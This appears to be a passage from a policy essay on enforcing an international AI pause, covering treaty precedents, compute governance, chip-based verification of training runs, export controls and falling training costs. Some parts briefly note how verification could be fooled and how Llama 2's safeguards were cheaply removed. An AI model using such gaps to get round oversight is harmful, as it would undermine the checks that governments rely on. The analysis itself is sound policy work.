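
| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Chance of detection needed, if it comes in time | Chance needed, if it comes too late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 10% |
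| 50 | 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 90% | No chance is high enough |

Barnett thought a country that broke an AI pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 900. A treaty could still deter cheating on that scale, but only with excellent inspectors who find violations early.

Inspectors can raise *p*, but *L* depends on what other governments are willing to do. For the United States and China, *L* is harder to raise, because no coalition could punish either of them as it could punish a small country. If either cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started training again as soon as it found out. That may deter a country roughly level with its rival, but probably not one that expects to be far ahead by the time it is caught.

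The gain from cheating also depends on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is. Suppose a country would gain 100 from powerful AI if it worked and lose 400 if it caused a catastrophe. With a catastrophe risk of *x*, the project is worth 100 × (1 − *x*) − 400 × *x*, which is negative for any *x* above 20%. A government that thinks the risk is higher has no reason to cheat if holding back would prevent the catastrophe. But if it expects a rival to go ahead anyway, it faces the danger in either case and may prefer to be first. Inspectors are therefore useful for assuring governments that their rivals are complying, as well as for catching those that cheat.

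### The plans of 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of early 1946 considered and rejected a plain ban on atomic bombs policed by inspectors. Reactors and enrichment plants serve both peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have had to watch rival national programmes for signs of bad intent. The report also questioned whether capable scientists would want a job that consisted only of policing.

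The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous operations. Nobody would have to guess at a country's intentions, because any enrichment plant that the authority didn't run would be a violation. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning and would still have plants on theirs.

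Bernard Baruch, who presented the American version to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The Soviet Union replied that countries should first ban and destroy atomic bombs, which only the United States had, and settle controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

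This gives some support to the world-government argument, because the best-informed people of the time thought that treaties and inspectors would not be enough. They asked for an agency with more power over one industry than any international body has ever had. But the agency never inspected anything, so its failure is not evidence about whether inspection works.

The leading country would not give up its advantage until controls were in place, and the country behind would not admit inspectors until it had caught up. AI raises the same problem for the United States and China, complicated by the fact that private companies now own most of what an international authority would have to take over.

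### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy had hoped to extend, is the clearest example of a ban without verification. It took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Governments began negotiating the addition of inspections in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

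In the calculation's terms, *p* was close to zero, and the question stayed unsettled for 13 years even after a deadly accident. This shows that a signature alone gives little assurance that a country will comply, but it doesn't show that inspectors would have failed. The closest parallel in AI is research on better methods, which small teams can do in ordinary offices. The research bans in MIRI's draft treaty therefore face much the same difficulty as the biological treaty, while its limit on large training runs is more like the bans that governments inspect.

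Governments have had more success with chemical weapons. Since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have watched countries destroy their declared stockpiles and have visited commercial plants that handle listed chemicals. Nearly every country has joined the organisation. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes.

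The failures have mostly involved chemical weapons that countries did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had since used sarin and chlorine. Members may demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Like AI, the chemical industry is large, commercial and private, and inspections have caused it little trouble. However, chemical weapons are of limited use to a modern army, so countries gave up little by renouncing them.

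Nuclear weapons are a better test, because many governments have strongly wanted them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material that countries without the bomb declare under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Its inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the operators' records. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

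The agency's worst failure came in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until the Gulf War of 1991 exposed it. Governments responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors did find in 1992 that the country's plutonium figures were inconsistent, but other governments could not agree on a penalty that would stop it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

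Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. American security guarantees probably explain part of the difference, so it is hard to say how much international inspections achieved. Enforcement has also sometimes been violent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Still, governments managed without a world state to limit the spread of a technology that gives its owners great power.

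The greatest weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for an AI pause is that it let five powers keep their nuclear weapons. It has worked mainly on countries weaker than those that enforce it, while an AI pause would have to bind the two strongest. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent in that respect. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991, with inspectors from each side at the other's bases. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. That is a long time for an agreement between rivals, but neither side could have gained much by cheating because both had plenty of other missiles.

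Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that nuclear arms control is a good model for setting thresholds and opening crisis channels but a bad one for enforcement. The data, methods, computers and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy, so he thinks a pause would depend on trust, which the United States and China lack.

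His main evidence is that after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese firm SMIC still made 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. But China never agreed to those restrictions, and a country may respond quite differently to limits that bind both it and its rival than to a rival's attempt to hold it back.

Amir prefers rules that he thinks each country would want to follow whatever the others do, such as requiring a human to authorise any lethal force. But a commander whose enemy reacts in seconds might not want to follow that rule.

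A government can also sign a ban in good faith and then fail to control its own people. During China's campaign against smog in the 2010s, local officials under-reported emissions to protect their industries until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials who are proud of a local AI company might do the same. The IAEA already inspects some of China's civilian nuclear sites, though, so foreign inspectors would not be entirely new there.

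### What tax havens show

Barnett's comparison with tax havens is in one way better than the comparison with weapons treaties, because tax havens keep making money by refusing to cooperate. But their record is more mixed than he suggested. For decades, tax authorities had little success in getting information from banks in secretive countries. In 2010 the United States passed a law that imposed a 30% charge on payments from America to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. Most banks complied, and more than 100 jurisdictions now exchange account information automatically.

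Low corporate tax rates have been harder to eliminate. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15%, but the United States later secured an exemption for its multinationals.

So defection continued despite pressure, though some of it ended when one powerful country used its control over something the banks needed. Havens also survive partly because rich countries tolerate them, and a few are territories of rich countries. A government that believed AI might kill everyone would presumably be less tolerant. The analogy is weakest on the effect of a single defector, since a tax system can lose some revenue every year and carry on, but one large country that ignores an AI pause could make it pointless for everyone else.

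### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments discussed AI oversight in the autumn of 2026, but none of their agreements required anyone to stop training. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This body would check compliance and call meetings but have no power to compel anyone, which would make it more like the IAEA than the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan.

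The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, were further apart. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). China has less to lose from its position, since limits on frontier AI would mostly restrain American companies.

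At the same meeting, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted systems that would let states assess and verify one another's capabilities. Starting with such a ban is sensible on the calculation above, because few governments would gain much by breaking it, but it would not limit the race for more powerful AI.

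Two days later the United States and China did agree to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it gives neither country any means of checking what the other is training.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration remained open to new signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United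 Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

The companies promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on what anyone may build. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

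In September, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he called on governments to develop, within a year, a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight. His term ends in December, before that deadline. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) calls international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead.

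Participants in the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They meant the pools to support development, but the pools could also help enforce an AI agreement. The nuclear treaty attracted members partly by promising them peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspectors. Access to shared chips could attract members in the same way, and a country that depended on the chips would stand to lose them if it cheated.

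### A short pause and an indefinite one

For a pause of a few years, precedents suggest a treaty could be enough. It would need to bind only the few countries able to train the largest models, and a country that cheated would gain only a limited head start before the others were free to resume. Rival powers have accepted inspectors on those terms before. But governments negotiated over chemical weapons for more than a decade, and the treaty took another four years to come into force. A short pause could easily end before inspectors arrived, so governments that might want one would have to build the inspection system beforehand.

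An indefinite pause is much harder to sustain. If an agreement has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has an 86% chance of surviving three years but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. The real risk would change over time, since habit might lower it and cheaper training would raise it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably the most successful long-term precedent, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building bombs. The world has lived with those exceptions, but it might not be able to live with even one country building a superintelligence. On this point, the history supports Barnett and Belrose.

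The history of nuclear arms control gives much less support to the idea that governments would create a world state to close gaps in enforcement. When the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, they accepted an arms race. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they imposed sanctions and then largely tolerated its nuclear weapons. They did not give an international authority the power to force a great power to comply in either case. If they behaved the same way over AI, an indefinite pause would be more likely to lapse than to lead to a world government.

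## Why computer chips are easier to police than genes, nanomachines or ideas

Inspectors need physical things to check, and Joy had pointed out that ideas, "unlike uranium or plutonium", need no mining or refining. The atomic bomb project had ended in a large and difficult last step, the Trinity test of July 1945, but he saw no reason why self-copying technologies should have one. He worried that the breakthrough might come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

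Joy counted machine intelligence among these technologies, and AI has so far turned out differently from what he expected. The ideas behind modern language models circulate freely in papers and code, but turning them into a leading model takes a huge, difficult training run on scarce computer chips.

The comparison with uranium no longer holds once a model has been trained. The finished model is a file that people can copy as easily as any idea, so a government that relies on controlling chips has to act before or during training.

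### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. It compares computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, and finds that computing power does best on four properties: outsiders can detect it, its owners can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and very few suppliers produce it. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. One of the nineteen, Richard Ngo, has also warned that AI regulation could end in totalitarianism.

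Large computing clusters are the easiest to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling. A building that uses so much power needs permits, a grid connection and large cooling equipment, and satellites can usually spot it. An owner might hide one underground or inside a factory, though in early 2024 nobody had shown that this could work for an AI supercomputer. Finding the building also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, since most data centres handle plenty of work unrelated to AI.

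A chip is easy to withhold because it is a physical object that can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off everyone else's access. A published algorithm is harder to withhold because its readers already have it, and copies remain even if the original paper is removed. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Inspectors can count chips and calculate the most computation they could perform, because manufacturers publish how many operations each chip performs per second. For example, 10,000 H100s running perfectly for 30 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly enough to train GPT-4. Inspectors can't similarly calculate what a group of researchers could produce by counting them.

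These properties weaken the first premise of the reach argument, because the forbidden work now needs uncommon equipment. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could supervise all of these AI chips without inspecting anyone's phone, laptop or games console.

Policing chips helps only if the danger comes from very large models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, so even the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty would not have stopped it. A similar model that helped someone design a pathogen could also fall under the limit. Finished models can also be made less safe with little computing power. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model (the adjustable numbers set in training), researchers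 removed its safety features with a single GPU and $200.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Advanced AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and ASML sells only around fifty a year.

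Most of the machines that matter for AI go to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for chips in the 10-nanometre class and below, and Samsung had the rest. By 2025 TSMC earned about 70% of the revenue from all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips. Nvidia, which designs chips but does not make them, had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023. Google and others have since expanded their own designs, but TSMC makes many of those too, so competition among designers has done little to reduce the industry's dependence on TSMC. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the fast memory that the chips need.

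The finished chips go into data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. The largest have grown much bigger since then. Colossus, the supercomputer Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips in 2025 and needed around 300 megawatts. Other companies were building sites to use more than a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Inspectors would therefore have more sites to visit than in 2023, but the most important ones have become harder to hide.

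The AI chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one in one respect, because some steps in making the chips have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their export controls, covers equipment with both civilian and military uses, and each kind of item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

In other respects chips are harder to police than uranium. They aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't find them with a radiation detector and inspectors can't identify them by their emissions. Like a centrifuge, a chip does the processing and isn't used up by it, so smugglers who obtain chips can train AI models on them for years.

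The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear bombs is how much a thief gains. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can skip the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium. History suggests that designs alone have rarely been enough. A government that guarded every chip could still lose control of a model if a company published its weights.

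### What a chip could reveal about a training run

A count of chips shows what their owner could have trained. To find out what the owner did train, inspectors would need records, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to keep them. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. His design has three parts:

- **On the chip.** A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a fragment, which changes at every step of the training. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause it, copy the fragment and store a short code calculated from the copy. The code works like a fingerprint. It matches that copy and no other, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
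- **In the data centre.** The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with the training data in order, the settings and regular snapshots of the whole model. Inspectors would ask for the transcript behind each fingerprint and repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched. They would do this on computers that both sides trusted, cut off from any network, so that they never saw the company's raw data.
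- **In the supply chain.** Governments would keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting from the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the 14-nanometre class or better.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction *q* of the chips hold evidence of a forbidden training run, the chance that none of *s* randomly chosen chips holds any is (1 − *q*)ˢ. For a 90% chance of finding at least one chip with evidence, *s* must be at least log 0.1 / log (1 − *q*). If one chip in a hundred holds evidence, 230 inspections are enough, however many chips there are.

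Shavit applied a more detailed version of this to the whole world. He assumed there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A month-long training run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 1,300 of them, or one in 8,000. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month after it ended, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

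A lower limit would require more inspectors. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would need roughly ten times as many, or 2,300, and more still if the world had more than ten million chips. The calculation also covers only the detection of runs at least twice as large as the limit. But even several thousand inspectors would be fewer than the police officers in some large cities, and they would work in data centres. If the scheme worked, it would be a strong argument against the claim that limiting training today requires a police state.

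Shavit's scheme does not work yet, as the LessWrong commenter who feared control over machine minds pointed out in 2023. Shavit himself described the gaps. No one can reliably distinguish a genuine transcript from a forged one, and researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test. The chip's software cannot always distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to keep some chips outside the scheme. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all.

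Shavit also did not try to control what people do with a model once it exists. Enforcing such rules through hardware, he wrote, would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he considered highly unacceptable, and Joy's critics would have agreed. He proposed intervening earlier, while the activity still needed a data centre.

### DNA suppliers as a partial chokepoint

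Joy and his critics both assumed that genetics and nanotechnology had no physical input scarce enough to control. This was not quite right for genetics even in 2000, when biologists were ordering short pieces of DNA by post. In 2002 researchers in New York State reported building a working poliovirus from such pieces. In 2017 a Canadian team reported recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from longer fragments bought from a commercial supplier.

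These experiments supported Joy's fear that published knowledge would let people build viruses. But both teams had to buy their DNA, so the supplier accounts George Dyson mentioned in 2000 turned out to be important. Since 2009 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of leading companies, has checked customers' identities and compared their orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. By a common estimate, its members have about 80% of the market.

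The checks on DNA orders are far from reliable. In 2006 journalists at *The Guardian* bought a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it sent to a private address. More recently, researchers at MIT used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Many governments leave screening to the companies, and some laboratories now have benchtop machines that let them make short pieces of DNA instead of ordering them.

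DNA screening also has to be much stricter than chip control to give the same protection. A smuggler with one AI chip can do almost nothing that matters, because a large training run needs thousands. A person with one complete viral genome, and the skill to turn it into a live virus, may need nothing else, since the virus copies itself. Stopping 95% of illegal purchases would therefore work well against large training runs but could still allow a plague.

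Even so, screening is a counterexample to the claim that inspectors would have to enter every basement. Suppliers have a duty to screen, and the customers they question are mostly laboratories and companies.

### Watching for the heat of replicators

One proposal for nanotechnology appeared in the same month as Joy's essay and partly in response to it. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how fast "gray goo" could consume living nature and whether anyone would notice in time. He proposed watching for the goo's heat.

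His smallest plausible replicator had about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one such machine could convert all life on Earth in about two hours. But taking living matter apart and rebuilding it uses a lot of energy, around 100 megajoules per kilogram by his estimate, and most of that becomes heat. Replicators working at top speed would therefore be detected almost immediately. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, near the threshold at which he expected climate monitoring to detect them immediately, they would need about 20 months to finish.

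Freitas therefore recommended that satellites continuously watch the Earth's surface in infrared and that authorities investigate any hot spot that developed quickly. He admitted that slower replicators could escape detection, although they would need many years. He also wanted direct sampling of land, sea and air.

In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, from May 2000, a mailing-list subscriber objected that an attacker could first scatter the replicators as dust over several months. Billions of them might then start to grow simultaneously around the world, leaving no single hot spot to investigate. A reply suggested adding a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to analyse air and water, like the network of seismometers that detects nuclear tests.

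None of this is a chokepoint in the way that chips are. Heat would reveal replicators that had already been released, whereas a data centre is visible while the model is still in training. A government also could not withhold the ingredients, because the designs Freitas considered used eight elements, mostly common ones such as carbon, oxygen and silicon. Sulphur was the one most likely to limit their replication. The difficulty of the engineering might have held up an attacker. Freitas thought such machines would take a long and deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to arise by accident, as Joy had feared they might. If so, a government could have watched a few expert teams, at least for a time.

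Freitas's calculations also show how far monitoring might have to go without a chokepoint. To protect people from replicators designed to kill, he considered putting about 100 billion microscopic monitors into each human body to examine every cell once a day. Together they would take up a tenth of a cubic centimetre. A larger fleet would inspect the cells of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year. He offered these as illustrations of the surveillance required. The monitors would look for machines and ignore what people said or thought, but they would be more physically intrusive than the bathroom inspectors Postrel had imagined.

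He did support one narrow ban, an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, with exemptions for biology and computer simulations. But he did not want to give up nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which he later wrote with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, argues that attempts to block the research would fail and mainly delay the people working on defences.

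The table below applies the four properties to each technology. The entries for chips and software draw on Sastry and colleagues.

| | Can outsiders detect it? | Can anyone withhold it? | Can inspectors count it? | How few suppliers are there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium | Yes, by its radiation and the plants that enrich it | Yes | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Few enrichment plants; several makers of each kind of equipment |
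| Synthetic DNA | Suppliers see the orders; the product is easy to hide | Partly; suppliers can refuse, but living cells can copy it | Yes when sold, but one copy may be enough | Dozens of companies, plus benchtop machines |
| Nanomachines (hypothetical) | Only when many are active, by their heat | Not by controlling materials, which are common | No, once they copy themselves | None exist; at first, perhaps a few expert teams |
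| AI software, including finished models | Hardly at all | Only until someone publishes or steals it | Not the copies | Few developers at the frontier; anyone can pass on a copy |
| AI chips | Yes, in large clusters | Yes | Yes, by number and speed | One maker of EUV machines; one dominant manufacturer |

Chips compare well even with uranium, which governments have controlled fairly effectively for decades. But this advantage is fragile because, as the row for software shows, it depends on stopping a model before it becomes a file. It also depends on how much computation dangerous AI needs, and that amount is falling.

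### The power of whoever holds the chokepoint

When a technology depends on a scarce input such as chips, the authorities have fewer people to watch, which weakens the argument that halting it would require widespread surveillance. But scarcity also gives unusual power to whoever controls the supply, so it can strengthen the argument that such power would be abused.

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over computing to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". In early 2024 many companies and institutions controlled the world's computing power. A regulator that decided who could use large amounts of it would centralise control of an increasingly important economic and political resource. Companies might try to capture the regulator and use it against competitors. Officials might deny chips to a critic's project, or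 collect information about training runs that spies would want to steal. Hackers would target any mechanism for switching off chips remotely.

Chip controls carry a different danger from the one Joy's critics described. Searching every basement would take an enormous number of agents, and citizens would almost certainly notice them. An official can refuse a licence for 50,000 chips without any agents, and possibly without attracting attention beyond the industry. If AI becomes essential to business, research and politics, such refusals could shape a society even without police raids.

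On the other hand, a small number of written decisions about large companies is much easier to supervise than millions of searches. The companies have lawyers and can go to court, which people whose homes are searched can rarely do. Sastry and colleagues want legislators to restrict what a regulator may control and what information it may demand, and to provide for judicial review and public reports. It is uncertain whether such limits would last, and Joy's critics raised the same question about any enforcer. But this regulator would have a limited job, and courts and legislatures in democracies have had some success in restraining such agencies.

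No single country has the whole supply chain. The Netherlands has the lithography machines, Taiwan the main factories, South Korea much of the memory and the United States most of the chip design. Each could obstruct a government that tried to use the chokepoint alone, if it was willing to defy an ally. China has the least say, and therefore the strongest reason to build its own supply chain. Aggressive use of the chokepoint may speed up that effort and so shorten the time the other countries keep control.

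### From controlling chips to controlling their users

American export controls give an idea of how this power develops in practice. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a company can still train a model on chips it rents over the internet from a data centre in a third country. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to escape an AI pause in the same way.

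The controls now extend to the people who use the chips. In January 2026 the US government revised its policy on selling certain advanced chips to China. Buyers there had to vet their own customers and make sure that nobody on an American blacklist used the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In June another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), described guidance confirming that a licence requirement can depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary cannot avoid it by operating abroad.

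In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS (2026) calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from that second requirement.

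To comply, the operator of a data centre in Singapore has to know who its large customers are and who ultimately owns them. This resembles the American law that made foreign banks report their American customers, and it is much more limited than monitoring private citizens. But the US government began by controlling the sale of chips and, four years later, also controls who may use them in other companies' data centres abroad. Each extension closed a gap left by the previous rule. Hanson expects regulation to grow in much this way, although so far it has extended along the supply chain to large customers but not to personal computers.

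The rule also sorts customers by nationality rather than by what they are computing, so a Chinese company that wants to forecast the weather may need the same permission as one that wants to train a frontier model. Shavit hoped that verifying what a chip had been used for would let governments relax such restrictions. Without verification, a government that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply can do little more than decide which buyers to trust.

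American companies can still train models of any size, while their Chinese competitors lose access to the hardware. The government justifies this on grounds of national security, and a reader may well agree, but the purpose is not to make AI safer. The policy confirms that a state controlling a chokepoint will use it for its own ends, as Tabarrok predicted of governments that regulate AI while racing to build it.

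Who wrote the rule is also a concern. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". One unusual rule is weak evidence of abuse, and Congress and the courts can still overturn it. But it shows how easily control over chips can move from a specialist agency to officials closer to the president, which is a good reason to set limits on these powers before a pause expands them.

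## How cheaper training could widen surveillance again

A government that polices chips can leave ordinary people alone only while a dangerous training run needs far more chips than they own. Barnett argued in 2023 that falling costs would eventually end this situation. When that happens depends mainly on how fast AI developers learn to do the same training with less computation.

### How many chips a training run needs

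The number of chips follows from the size of the run and the time available:

chips needed = operations required ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

A chip's utilisation is the share of its top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips fall short of that speed because they spend a lot of time waiting for data. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁵ operations, a little fewer than GPT-4's, and uses chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. At 40% utilisation, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 3,200 chips. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, according to Scher and colleagues, so 3,200 would have cost about $100 million.

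Now suppose that better methods reduce the operations needed for the same result every year, by a factor of three or a factor of six:

| Years from now | Chips needed if operations fall threefold a year | Chips needed if they fall sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,070 | 540 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13 | Under 1 |
| 6 | 4.4 | Under 1 |
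| 7 | 1.5 | Under 1 |
| 8 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

At the faster rate, someone could do the run after four years with about $80,000 worth of chips. Well before then, inspectors would have trouble finding the chips. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The run in the example would need fewer than 100 chips within two years at the faster rate and in a little over three at the slower one.

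The table assumes that chips get no faster. If their speed doubled every two and a half years, the run would fit on one chip after about four years instead of four and a half, or six instead of a little over seven. The table also assumes that the run must finish within 90 days. Anyone willing to wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips.

The assumption that the best methods reach everyone is more doubtful, because leading laboratories keep many of theirs secret. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders would have to rediscover such methods, steal them or do without them, so the dates in the table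 are probably too early for most people.

Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous system would take, and 10²⁵ is only an example. If the dangerous run takes 10²⁷ operations today, it needs 320,000 chips, more than the Colossus supercomputer had in 2025. If the number of chips needed falls sixfold a year, starting from 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁵ adds only about two and a half years before the run fits on one chip, or about four years if the number falls threefold a year.

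### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

The calculation holds one level of ability fixed and estimates how cheap it becomes to train a system that reaches it. That is the right approach for a system that would be dangerous no matter what other systems existed, such as one that could help a novice make a plague or one that nobody could control. Other dangers depend on a system being more capable than its rivals. An AI that breaks into computers is less of a threat if defenders have a better one, and a country gains a military advantage only from systems its rivals lack.

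A developer with a fixed supply of chips builds better systems every year but still falls behind the leaders, who also buy more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts AI models on a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year. Better methods without extra computation would have added about 0.3. At those rates, the developer with a fixed supply of chips would fall behind by about 1.25 in five years, somewhat more than the 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

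In an open race, governments concerned about relative advantage can keep watching a few enormous data centres. As Hanson pointed out, this stops working once the rules hold the leaders back. A small secret project that would otherwise be years behind could then produce the most capable system in the world, so the fixed level of capability matters more under a pause than in an open race.

### How fast the requirement is falling

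The sixfold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation comes in several sizes built with the same methods, so the differences between sizes show how much computation alone improves a model.

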